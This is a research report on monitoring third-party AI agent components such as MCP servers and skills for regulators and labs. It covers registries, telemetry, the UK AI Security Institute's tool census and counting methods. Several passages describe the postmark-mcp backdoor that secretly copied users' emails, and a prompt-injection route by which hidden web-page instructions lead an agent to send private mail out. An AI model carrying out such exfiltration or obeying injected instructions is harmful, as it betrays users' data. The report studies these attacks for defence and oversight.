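# Monitoring third-party AI agent components across the ecosystem as a resource for governance

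## What agent components are and what can be observed about them

An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over several steps by calling tools. A chatbot asked to chase an unpaid invoice drafts a reminder, while an agent can look up the invoice, find the customer's address and send the email. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies how companies can find agents that their staff run without approval. It defines an agent as software that contains a connection to a language model, a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and tools that act on the surroundings, such as a command line or a browser.

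Third parties write many of the tools that AI agents use. Anyone can build an add-on that lets an agent send mail, query a database or make a payment, and publish it for strangers to install. A component is any third-party item that extends an agent in this way. Components often work with the user's own files and credentials, and no single company has a full record of which components agents use or what those components do. Systematic monitoring over years might give regulators and AI labs a better record. How much it improves depends on what traces components leave and who keeps them.

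### Hosts, tools, servers, skills and plugins

The host is the application that runs the agent and decides which components the agent may load and call. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the code editor Cursor are both hosts. A tool is one function that an agent can call, such as "send email" or "read file". To call a tool, the model writes out the tool's name and inputs, such as a recipient and a message. The host passes these to the program that runs the tool, then returns the result to the model, which picks its next step.

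An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), one host can run several clients, the parts that connect to servers, so the same agent may have email, calendar and payment tools. Some servers are local, meaning the host starts the program on the user's machine, where it runs with that user's account permissions. Despite the name, a local server may be a short script on a laptop. Other servers are remote, meaning the program runs on its operator's computers and the host reaches it at a web address.

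A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. The Agent Skills specification requires only one file, containing a name, a description of up to 1,024 characters, and instructions in any form. A skill for chasing invoices might explain which ledger to check and when to use a firmer tone. The agent would still need a way to send the email, provided by an MCP server or the host. *@Skills* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new way of distributing skills, reports that companies such as Stripe and Cloudflare now publish a command-line program together with a skill containing instructions for using it, which spares them from maintaining a server.

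A plugin is generally an installable bundle, but the term's meaning varies by product. Yin and colleagues found that a plugin in Claude Code contains skills, MCP servers and other extensions, while the app for OpenAI's Codex lists plugins and skills side by side. Cursor treats plugins and skills as two of seven kinds of extension. A total count of plugins across the three products would therefore combine different kinds of components.

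A registry is a public catalogue where people find and install components. The official MCP Registry lists servers, and older package registries such as npm, the main public store of JavaScript code, hold the program files for many of the local ones. ClawHub lists skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026.

### The life of an email tool

Postmark sends email on behalf of other companies' software. In September 2025 someone impersonated it on npm with an MCP server called postmark-mcp. According to Postmark, the impostor built trust over 15 versions and then, in version 1.0.16, added a backdoor that sent blind copies of users' emails to an outside server. The security firm Koi traced the theft to one added line. The rest was Postmark's own code, which the attacker had copied and published under the same name.

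An email tool of this kind can leave records at seven stages. A payment tool would leave mostly the same records, with a ledger in place of the mail log.

| Stage | Record | Who holds it | Missing from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Program files, version number, date, publisher's account | Package registry such as npm | The publisher's intentions; the code of a remote server |
| Listing | Name, short description, link to a package or web address | Component registry | Tool definitions; private components; any sign of use |
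| Download | Running count | Package or skill registry | The number of people behind the count, and whether they kept the component |
| Installation | Configuration file or skill folder | The user's machine, sometimes an employer's inventory | Whether the component ever ran |
| Reading by the model | Tool descriptions and skill text in the session | Host | Whether the text changed what the model did |
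| Call | Tool name, time, permission decision, sometimes the inputs | Host, network gateway, server operator | On the host's side, what the server did with the call |
| Effect | Sent-mail log or payment ledger | Email or payment service and its customer | Which agent, component or instruction caused it |

The official registry lists servers but holds no code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, each record gives a server's name, where to find it, how to start it and a little descriptive data. The name ties the listing to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher has proved they control. This prevents an impostor from listing a server under Postmark's domain, but they could still list one under their own GitHub account. The registry leaves security scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that reuse its data, and it excludes servers on private networks.

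The registry also leaves out tool definitions, because its record format has no place for them. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded all 72,606 version records in August 2026, found no tool definitions, and had to recover them from source code, obtaining 69,027 from 4,238 code repositories. The registry does carry a description of each server, but Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, points out that this is at most 100 characters long and separate from the tool descriptions that a server sends to the host and the model reads.

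Download counts alone can't establish how many people use a component or how much harm it does. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, a researcher estimated that about 20% of the 15,000 users who had downloaded postmark-mcp were actively using it, and that the server was taking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from perhaps 300 organisations. The email and organisation estimates both depend on the download count and a guess about active use. Going from 3,000 active users to 300 organisations also assumes about ten users in each. The developer soon deleted the package from npm, which stopped new downloads but left installed copies running.

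Evidence of installation is mostly on users' machines. Hosts keep configuration files that name the MCP servers a user has set up, and Canale and Soulis built a detector that reads them. These files exist even when the agent is idle, so they are evidence that a server was set up but not that it ran. The detector reads only the user's profile, so it misses servers that a developer has declared inside a project folder. Skills are even more scattered. Yin and colleagues counted 54 different project-level locations for skill folders across 75 agents.

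Next the model has to read the component. For an MCP server, the host puts the tool descriptions into the model's context, the text the model works from. The Agent Skills format loads a skill in three steps. The name and description load at the start of every session, the full instructions when the agent activates the skill, and any extra files when the task requires them. A user can therefore install a skill whose instructions no model ever reads, and Yin and colleagues note that the user is not notified when the model fails to use a skill it should have used. Only the host is well placed to record any of this. Asking a live server for its tool descriptions may not show what a model read, because the July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lets hosts keep a cached copy of the tool list for a stated time.

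Records become more detailed and more private at the moment an agent calls a tool. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a trace that records separately how long each tool call waited for permission and how long it ran. Tracing is off by default. Customers who turn it on choose the collector that receives the data, and the software removes prompts, tool inputs and tool content unless customers ask for them. The log format for Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, has fields for the server's name, the tool's name and the inputs, and cuts long strings at 512 characters. A company can also observe some calls through a gateway, a checkpoint it puts between its staff and outside services. Since the July release, a call to a remote server carries the tool's name in a header that the gateway can read without opening the message. Calls to a local server can't be observed this way,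 because the server and the host exchange messages inside one machine.

None of these call records would have caught postmark-mcp. The agent asked for an email to one recipient, and the server added a second after the call had left the host, so even a host log that recorded every input in full would look normal. The extra address would appear in the mail service's log, which is where Postmark told users to look.

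### What a component declares, what the host permits and what happens

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of ClawHub, distinguishes what a component declares, what the host's policy permits, and what an actual call does.

Components can declare what they do, but these declarations are often missing and can be false. An MCP server can label a tool as, for example, read-only or potentially destructive. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) stress that these labels are hints, which a host must distrust unless it trusts the server. An author can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, and many authors supply no labels. Skills have an experimental field for listing tools the skill may use without asking, but formal declarations seem rare there too. Xiong and Zhang searched ClawHub's skills for signs of sensitive abilities such as running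 commands or reading credentials. Of 153,986 matches, only 450 came from declared fields; the rest came from patterns in the text. Those text matches show only what a skill mentions, which may include commands that no agent ever runs.

The same skill text can give an agent different powers on different machines, because hosts differ in what they permit. One host asks the user before sending every email, another approves them all, and a third has no email tool. User approval is a limited safeguard, since a user who approved each email sent through postmark-mcp would also have approved the theft.

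A tool's behaviour at run time depends on which other tools are in the same session. The MCP maintainers give the example of a tool that searches a mailbox, which does little harm alone. If the session also includes a tool that reads web pages and another that sends messages, an attacker can use instructions hidden in a page to make the model find private mail and send it out. Because the risk comes from the combination, no record about a single component can fully describe it. Crawling a registry collects only declarations about components. Observing permissions requires data from hosts, and observing behaviour requires logs or evidence from incidents.

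### Why components differ from ordinary software packages

Ordinary packages also come from strangers, and attackers have long hidden malicious code in them. The postmark-mcp attack was similar in most respects. Its malicious code came in a numbered release that researchers could download and read.

Two features of agent components weaken that kind of inspection. The first is that plain text can direct the agent. A library does nothing until a program calls its code, but a skill that contains no code can still lead an agent to run commands, open files or contact a website, using abilities the host already has. A tool's description can also influence the agent, because the model reads it when deciding what to do. An inspector looking for dangerous code must therefore also work out what the text would lead a model to do, which can differ between models and hosts.

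A remote server can also change without a new release. According to the Model Context Protocol project's registry documentation, a version's metadata is fixed once published, and an update needs a new version number. But for a remote server, the fixed record may be little more than a web address, and the operator can replace the program at that address at any time. If postmark-mcp had been remote, its author could have added the same line without releasing version 1.0.16, and Koi would have had no file to examine.

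The registry records a change to a server's remote address when the publisher files a new version, but it does not record a change to the program behind an unchanged address. Kraishan found that among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their name. The protocol did not notify users who had already installed them. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a user's software can tell a migration from a takeover. The figure of 370 also does not indicate how often programs change behind an unchanged address.

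### Snapshots, telemetry and observatories

A snapshot is a dated, unaltered copy of what a registry showed at one time. Researchers need a series of snapshots because registries overwrite their history. Bharti found that the official MCP Registry resets a server's publication date whenever a new version appears. All 225 servers that changed version between two snapshots also had a new date. An early attempt to use this date to estimate how long descriptions last gave a plausible but wrong answer. Bharti then used 120 saved observations of the registry over 89 days. Sources can also vanish. While Xiong and Zhang were working, ClawHub's public archive of skill files went offline and the text of user comments disappeared from its pages. Only part of their first crawl survived because a later crawl reused the same storage.

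Telemetry is data that systems record and send about what is installed, what runs and what happens. *AI Agent Observability*, from OpenTelemetry, a project that develops common formats for such data, names three kinds: traces, which follow one request through its steps; metrics, which are running measurements such as the number of calls; and logs, which record single events. Telemetry can show which components are used, but only on systems whose owners have agreed to record it, while snapshots can cover everything a registry makes public, including components nobody uses.

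An observatory is an organisation or service that collects data about agent components across many registries, hosts or companies over a long period. The UK AI Security Institute's monitor of agent tools is an early example.

One company's logs can't show how agent components are used across the ecosystem. If Anthropic released everything it holds about Claude Code, much of the detailed telemetry would be missing, because it goes to collectors that customers run. The release would also lack calls from Codex or Cursor to an email server that Claude Code also calls. That server's operator would have calls from all three products, but only to that server, and npm would have records of downloads but not of calls. An employer monitoring its network would mostly see encrypted connections, as Canale and Soulis note, without knowing which program opened them. Because the users of a coding agent are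 largely software developers, its logs would also reveal a good deal about database tools but very little about the components an accounts department uses to pay suppliers.

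## Choosing the decisions the data should inform

An observatory can't collect every record that registries, hosts and employers keep about agent components. Most data holders would refuse such a request, and much of the data would help nobody. The best guide to what to collect is the decisions the data will inform. For example, a financial regulator deciding whether to question banks about payment agents needs a rough picture of the whole market, while a lab that suspects an email server of stealing mail needs same-day evidence about one version of one program.

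### From a decision to a measurement

Regulators could use component data to decide where to send questionnaires, which sector to examine and when to issue a warning. AI labs decide which components to list in their directories, which to block and which an agent may use only with a person's approval. Each decision determines what to measure (the indicator), the level at which someone acts (the threshold) and how old the data can be before the decision gets worse (the tolerable delay).

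How old the data can be depends on how fast harm builds up. Postmark-mcp stole an estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, so a lab that relied on a monthly report could have acted only after 90,000 to 450,000 were stolen. A regulator planning a questionnaire can use older data, since firms will take weeks to answer it.

The threshold for acting depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C be the cost of acting against a harmless component, L the loss from leaving a harmful one alone, and p the probability that the component is harmful. If acting prevents the whole loss, its expected cost is (1 − p)C, while the expected cost of doing nothing is pL. Acting is cheaper when p is above C / (C + L). Suppose wrongly blocking a popular browser tool would cost its users £1 million in lost work, and leaving a malicious one in place would cost £4 million. The lab should then block the tool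 once the probability that it is malicious passes 20%. Weaker evidence can justify a questionnaire. If a needless one would cost firms £50,000 in staff time and overlooking a real problem would cost £5 million, the regulator should send it once the probability of a problem passes about 1%.

The table gives plausible requirements for six decisions.

| Decision | Indicator | What sets the threshold | Tolerable delay |
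|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator: where to send a questionnaire | New components for a type of task, and who publishes them | The small cost of asking needlessly | Months |
| Regulator: which sector to examine | Share of the sector's transactions that agents carry out | The level at which one failure could spread between firms | About a quarter |
| Regulator: when to warn | Confirmed harm and the number of people exposed | Harm that people can still avoid, against needless alarm | Days |
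| Lab: whether to list a component | Publisher's identity, tool definitions, scan results | Risk to users, against the value of the component | None after listing |
| Lab: whether to block a component | Behaviour of a particular version | Continuing harm, against broken workflows | Hours |
| Lab: whether to require approval | Size of an action and how hard it is to reverse | Possible loss, against constant interruptions | None, since the host must decide before the call |

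### How the proposal developed

The idea of systematic government monitoring of AI predates the current market in agent components. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as doing so repeatedly over time. They suggest that a government could first ask its departments where measurement would meet a need, then look for suitable tools. The purposes they describe include early warning, testing deployed systems against regulations, and deciding which research to fund.

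Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments set the objectives and keep the core datasets, while outside researchers do some of the work. Officials would analyse only what an ordinary customer could obtain, not companies' internal information. That would include public registries but exclude the call logs that hosts keep.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define "visibility" as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assess three ways to get it: identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They argue that testing before release is not enough because users later connect a model to outside tools, and two agents built on the same model may have different tools. They also give a reason for monitoring over years. If companies let agents screen and hire staff, a bias might become visible only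 across many companies and over a long period.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) comes closer to a working list. It pairs each item a government might request with a use and a drawback. For example, data on usage by sector could reveal over-reliance on AI in a critical industry, but might also show competitors where the market has gaps. Data on how much an application uses tools would help officials judge how autonomously it could operate, although the choice of tools may be a trade secret. Stein and colleagues recommend starting with a few items and revising the requests according to how useful they prove. They also want governments to link usage data to incidents, and incidents to remedies, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when reports about a medicine lead it to add a warning or withdraw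 the product.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since documented how unsettled monitoring practice is. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) reports the results and sorts monitoring into six kinds: whether a system works, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale impacts. It covers individual AI systems and excludes measures of the wider ecosystem, such as adoption, so it is not a guide to running an observatory.

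Many of the problems still apply to an observatory. Participants told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do after finding an anomaly. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary, lists poor information sharing among the main gaps and the right frequency of monitoring among the open questions. An observatory that starts from a decision can at least partly address these problems. How much delay the decision can tolerate determines how often to collect data, and someone already knows what they will do with an alarming result.

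### The UK study of 177,436 tools

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, built its monitor of agent tools as part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes the method. Stein first searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a kind of public bookmark. He then added servers from Smithery, a component registry, and checked coverage against two well-known lists. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to remove documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers whose descriptions clearly defined their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

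The same model classified each tool as perception, reasoning or action. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. The model also classified each server by whether it was confined to a set environment, such as one company's service, or gave access to an open one, such as the web. Finally, it matched tools to the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 18,796 work tasks by choosing one of 12 broad areas and then narrowing down. Stein relies mainly on the broad areas because the narrower matches were less reliable.

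To check the labels, 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each classified 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on perception, reasoning or action, and 78% on the broad area of work. Six of them judged whether environments were open or confined, and agreed with the model 72% of the time. Stein also reports Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.7 for perception, reasoning or action but only about 0.3 for the other two, so the perception, reasoning or action labels are the most reliable. The 78% agreement on area of work is weaker evidence than it appears because 67% of the tools were for software and IT, and a person who always gave that answer would have matched the model on about two-thirds of them.

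The main finding is that action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, even though they made up only 36% of the tools published. Much of the growth came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. The rise was steeper among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. Tools for open environments rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved the ability to act. Servers mainly for software and IT work accounted for 90% of downloads.

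These shares measure installations rather than calls. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download data and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so an installation of a server with 20 tools counts twenty times as much as an installation of a server with one. Thirteen servers received 79.3% of npm downloads, so the totals would shift noticeably if the model mislabelled a few popular servers, and the success of a few browser tools could look like a change across the whole ecosystem.

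About half of downloads came from the United States and roughly a fifth from Western Europe. These shares are based on internet addresses for 528 servers with action tools on PyPI, the main registry for Python code, whose users are disproportionately Western. The paper is also inconsistent, giving the US share as 57% in its conclusion and China's share as 5% in the text but 11% in a table. A regulator could reasonably infer heavy American use from these numbers, but shouldn't use them to rank countries.

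Stein also searched the projects' histories for traces of AI coding assistants. The share of new servers with such traces in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If agents start building tools privately whenever they need them, the public count could stop growing while agents' abilities continue to expand. Stein accepts that the method would then stop being useful. The method already misses changes to existing servers because it uses a single description of each, from October 2025 or February 2026, so it could not have detected the line of code that made postmark-mcp malicious.

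### What a count of payment servers can establish

Stein chose payments as the worked example because financial authorities want early notice of agents that move money. Most action tools in the study support occupations with medium stakes, based on a survey that asked American workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. High-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the fitted curve predicted, but that curve explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations. The ratings also apply to jobs rather than tools, so a tool that processes medical images counts towards a doctor's work even though it can't prescribe anything.

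The payment measure is more direct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each server a score for what its tools can do:

- 0: nothing to do with payments.
- 1: reads payment information, such as invoices or a transaction history.
- 2: creates a payment request or link but does not carry out the payment.
- 3: carries out a payment through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal.
- 4: carries out a payment directly, as with a cryptocurrency transfer.

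Human labellers agreed with the model 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. Stein reports that servers able to execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards tools for direct cryptocurrency payments. The AI Security Institute's blog post about the same project, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives a count of 46 rising to over 1,200 by January 2026. Stein's count may include servers that only read invoices, because the paper's text refers to servers that can execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers with any payment tools.

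The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold over the period, while the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold, from 4,888 to 177,436. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payment servers may have grown with the ecosystem without becoming a larger part of it. Someone deciding whether finance deserves more attention than other sectors needs to know payment servers' share of the ecosystem as well as their number.

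Stein calls the score a scale of payment autonomy, but it is better understood as measuring how directly a tool can move money. Stein explains elsewhere in the paper that an agent's autonomy depends on how its owner configures it, not on its tools. For example, a server that scores 4 may be used by a host that asks the user to confirm every transfer.

It also misses payments through general-purpose tools. The instructions to the model give the example of a server that can run any command and operate the mouse and keyboard. That server scores 0 because payments are not its focus, but an agent could use it to fill in a checkout form. Other payments may bypass MCP servers. In Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), Bank of England staff describe separate protocols that let agents use online checkouts.

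A financial regulator could conclude from the count that developers have built many ways for agents to pay, that some of these transfer cryptocurrency directly, and that it is time to ask firms about them. The publishers' names would help the regulator decide whom to ask. The count does not show how many payments agents make, how much money they move, whether British banks are involved or whether anyone has lost money. The regulator also could not tell from 1,578 servers whether the financial system is in danger, because no one has established what number would be dangerous. Stein proposes that future work measure agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated and correlated their actions are, and early signs of stress in payment systems. Most of that data would have to come from payment companies and markets.

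### Whether the Bank of England used the monitor

It is not known whether the Bank or any other authority has used the monitor in a decision. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, described the Bank's work on AI in a letter to a parliamentary committee on 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She listed a survey of firms every two years, industry roundtables, a public-private consortium and meetings with market participants. She also said the Bank works with the AI Security Institute on risks from agents, but did not mention the monitor.

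Breeden also reports the kind of decision the monitor could inform. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. The committee thought that firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that this could change rapidly. The monitor may have contributed to the request, but Breeden's letter doesn't connect the two, and the Bank's surveys and industry contacts could have led to it anyway.

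The Bank's concern has grown since then. In June, Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that Breeden had signalled a need for AI rules specific to finance, pointing to agents in payments and trading. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee returned in November to what might happen when many agents respond to similar information. The Institute's work reaches the Bank by other routes. The industry body UK Finance (2026) notes that the Bank's July stability report drew on the Institute's tests of advanced models, though in relation to cyber risk. The evidence for the monitor would be stronger if the Bank said it had begun a questionnaire or an inquiry because of the tool counts.

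### Matching sources to decisions

Stein compares public tools with three other sources for governments tracking agents: web scraping (automatically collecting news, job adverts and company pages), interviews and surveys, and usage data from the companies that provide models or agents.

| Source | Early notice | Coverage | Detail about who uses agents | High-stakes uses | Effort and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
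| Public tools | Yes | Partial, mainly developers | Poor | Public tools only | Easy to automate |
| Web scraping | Yes | Partial | Partial | Public announcements only | Some questions need scraping on a large scale |
| Interviews and surveys | No, months or a year late | Partial, chosen firms | Good | Good, especially if firms must answer | Heavy staff time |
| Usage data | Partial, once use begins | Wide, if providers agree | Good | Partial, since providers may not monitor the riskiest uses | Can be automated, but needs private access |

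Stein recommends using public tools for early exploration, followed by surveys and usage data. In the payment case, a regulator could use the count to choose a topic, company announcements to find firms active in it, and a survey to learn what those firms actually do. An existing survey could serve for the last step, since the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have already run a fourth one for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

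The case for public tools as an early source rests on two examples. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August. A server for the wallet of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, appeared in January 2025. An official version followed in April, and Coinbase announced an agent wallet on its website in the middle of the year.

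Both examples show that a public tool can come months before an official product, but Stein picked them knowing the outcome. Many of the thousands of other servers in the dataset may never have led to a major product. To judge the value of the signal, an observatory would have to record its predictions in advance and count how many came true. Even a low success rate might be good enough for choosing the subject of a questionnaire, where a false alarm does little harm, but it would be a poor basis for a new rule.

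Labs can use the same early signal to prepare for new kinds of component, but deciding what an agent may do requires more detailed data. Stein points out that a host can permit or block a narrow tool by name, since a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and risk. A browser tool, however, can download either a necessary file or malware, and a user who had to review every step would soon tire of it. Stein suggests that hosts make permission depend on the context of each call, and that developers or regulators require a person to authenticate consequential actions such as large transfers. The indicator for a rule about large transfers is the amount of each payment, which the host needs before the money moves.

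## Counting components and their use over time

Regulators who use component data will often need to know about trends, such as whether payment tools are multiplying faster than other tools or whether their use is spreading beyond software companies. Measuring a trend requires at least two counts made in the same way. The UK study described each server only once, and many other studies of agent components rely on a single crawl. To compare 2026 with 2030, an observatory has to decide in advance what it will count and keep enough of the original data to redo the count when someone finds a mistake.

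### Building a census that can be repeated

An observatory could start its count with the official MCP Registry. Bharti found that the registry grew from 3,510 servers on 30 April 2026 to 18,966 on 28 July, and Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 on 22 August. The registry lacks many servers and doesn't list skills, so the observatory also needs to cover commercial registries such as Smithery, package registries, GitHub and the skill catalogues. It should publish a separate count for each source, because in a combined total, adding a source would look like growth in the ecosystem.

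The crawler must also confirm that it reached the end of each list. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports 29 remote addresses in the official registry and treats them as the full population. Afsar's August figures include 13,228 servers with a remote address. The counts may differ because they were taken on different dates, but a crawler that stopped after the first page would also produce a very low number. Afsar's program records how many pages it read and whether it finished.

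The next step is to remove duplicates. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol* (2025), Guo, Hao and colleagues built MCPCrawler, a program that collected listings from six registries between July and September 2025. It converts each registry's pages into a common format, then compares listings by GitHub address, the wording of names and descriptions, author, licence and recent activity. It merges pairs that score above a threshold and sends borderline pairs to a person. Skipping this step inflates the total. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 98,380 skills from two registries, the sum of 25,187 and 73,193. Both registries index skills on GitHub, so any skill listed in both is counted twice.

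Guo and colleagues collected 17,630 raw entries and judged 8,656 of them (49.1%) valid, although a table in the same paper gives 17,313 and 8,401. Their filter removed placeholders, unmodified copies and templates, and projects with no update for a year. In a manual check of 500 entries, it was 93.5% accurate at detecting invalid servers. But they also report that 21.9% of the servers that passed had been inactive for over a year, which is hard to reconcile with the filter or with the protocol's age, then less than ten months.

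A census meant for security should keep abandoned projects and label them, because people may keep running a server long after its author stops maintaining it. Removing them makes sense for a study of developer activity.

Trying to start a server is a more direct test of whether a listing is empty. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the official registry's 7,258 active local servers on npm and tried each one once, without fixing errors or supplying credentials. Only 195 (48.8%) started and answered. Another 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials and two had no package available. The margin of error is about five percentage points either way, and a few more might have started on a second attempt. In a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers, 16 answered, so a study limited to well-known servers would have overstated the share of the registry that works.

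To follow a component over time, the census needs an identifier that doesn't change. Names are a poor choice. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a survey of 1,470 working servers, found a tool called "search" on 32 of them, and Kraishan's 370 relocated servers kept their names when they moved to a new host. Xiong and Zhang tracked skills by ClawHub's internal ID and did not match a listing if two of its records had different IDs. An observatory also needs its own IDs, since the same server can have one ID on Smithery and another in the official registry. With each ID, it can store the publisher's account, the package, the remote address and a hash, which is a short code computed from the component's text that changes whenever the text does.

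Bharti's system checks the official registry every four hours and saves a snapshot if anything has changed. Three-quarters of the servers did not change in 89 days, so storing only the changes reduced 51 MB of hashes to 1.3 MB. Hashes can be compared reliably only if they are computed the same way each time. Bharti's scanner trimmed blank spaces before computing a hash, but a later check did not, so the check wrongly reported 34 of 781 descriptions as out of date.

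Changes are concentrated in a few servers, so extrapolating from a daily rate overstates how many servers change over a month. On a typical day 1.47% of servers changed. If each server had the same independent chance of changing each day, 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36%, would have changed within 30 days. Bharti measured 11.9%, because the same servers changed repeatedly. Rechecking only the most active 5% of servers would still have caught only about a tenth of those whose descriptions changed next. Roughly half of the changes were on servers that had just joined the registry and had no history. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and sweeping the whole registry periodically.

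Finally, the census has to distinguish "unknown" from "absent". *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) describes a crawler that tried to download 5,128 ClawHub entries and obtained 1,520 skills. The log recorded 286 failures, but a second attempt found 269 of those skills. The crawler had looked in a location that no longer existed or misread hyphens in authors' names. The status of the other 17 is still unknown, and the log has no entry for the roughly 3,300 other skills that the crawler failed to download. An observatory should record a component as "absent" only when it has good evidence that the component is gone.

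Treating missing data as zero can also create false patterns. In Xiong and Zhang's June snapshot, file counts were missing for 5.12% of the skills that had disappeared by July, but for only 0.38% of those that remained. Entering zero for the missing values would have made skills with few files look more likely to disappear.

### Growth and disappearance on ClawHub

Xiong and Zhang crawled ClawHub on 20 March, 22 June and 14 July 2026. The number of listings rose 95% in the 91 days to June, from 33,399 to 65,175. Because they had partly overwritten their first crawl, they reconstructed the March figure by adding the 31,031 June listings with creation dates before the March cutoff to about 2,400 that they had saved in March but could no longer find. Growth was almost the same under four definitions of a listing. By July the total was 68,096. The net gain had slowed from about 350 listings a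 day in the spring to about 130, so a forecast based on the spring alone would have been far too high.

Xiong and Zhang found that none of seven simple facts about a skill reliably predicted whether its listing would remain: downloads, stars, whether it had several versions, the number of versions, the number of files, whether it had scripts and the number of scripts. In the March data, skills that remained tended to have fewer downloads than those that disappeared. In the June data they tended to have more, but among the June skills created before the March cutoff they again tended to have fewer. A registry could have used a reliable predictor to decide what to review.

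This was a difficult test because only 1,601 of the June listings (2.5%) were gone 22 days later. Listings can also stay up for years after their authors lose interest. The same features might predict survival better over a longer period, but testing that would require the observatory to keep taking snapshots.

ClawHub's archive of skill files went offline during the study and was still unavailable on 19 July, so Xiong and Zhang had only the copy they had made in March. The June crawl recorded how many comments each listing had but could not retrieve any of their text. An observatory has to copy whatever it may need at each crawl, because the material may not be available later.

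### Estimating what the crawls missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of components. Suppose registry A lists 8,000 servers, registry B lists 6,000, and 3,000 appear on both. Half of B's servers are on A. If B is a fair sample of all servers, then A should contain about half of all servers too, and the total is about 16,000:

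N = (8,000 × 6,000) / 3,000 = 16,000

The two lists together contain 11,000 different servers, so the estimate implies that another 5,000 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a server more likely to be on the other. Registries that copy one another break this assumption. If B imports 2,000 servers from A, it lists 8,000 and shares 5,000 of them with A. The estimate falls to 12,800, although no server has disappeared. If B imports A's whole list, the estimate falls to 11,000, the number already known, and misses the 5,000 servers on neither list. Popular servers cause a similar error because most registries list them.

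MCPCrawler's figures illustrate the problem. MCP.so listed 16,646 servers and MCP Market listed 14,280, but all six registries together had only 16,950 different ones. If these counts are right, the two lists share at least 13,976 servers, and the formula gives a total of no more than about 17,000, which would mean the crawl missed almost nothing. But the lists probably overlap so much because the registries draw on each other or on the same GitHub projects.

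Guo and colleagues' figures don't establish how much the registries overlap. They report in one place that 41.9% of projects appear in more than one registry and in another that 32.3% do, while the listing totals imply at least 82%. The lower figures may cover only valid entries, or some registries may list the same server more than once.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the matching program recognises only 2,500 of the 3,000 shared servers in the first example, the estimate rises to 19,200. Servers that appear or shut down between the two crawls also reduce the overlap. An observatory should therefore crawl its sources at about the same time and publish a range. Even a good estimate covers only components that could have appeared on a public list, so it excludes a company's internal tools.

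### What download counters record

A census of listings can't show which components people use, so most studies rely on download counts. npm's *numeric precision matters*, a post from 2014, explains that npm counts every successful delivery of a package file. The count includes downloads by servers that build software automatically, mirrors that copy the registry and robots that analyse every package. It leaves out installations from a copy already saved on the user's machine. In 2016 npm estimated that about 66% of installations needed no download. Automated downloads raise the count and saved copies lower it, so no fixed factor converts downloads into users.

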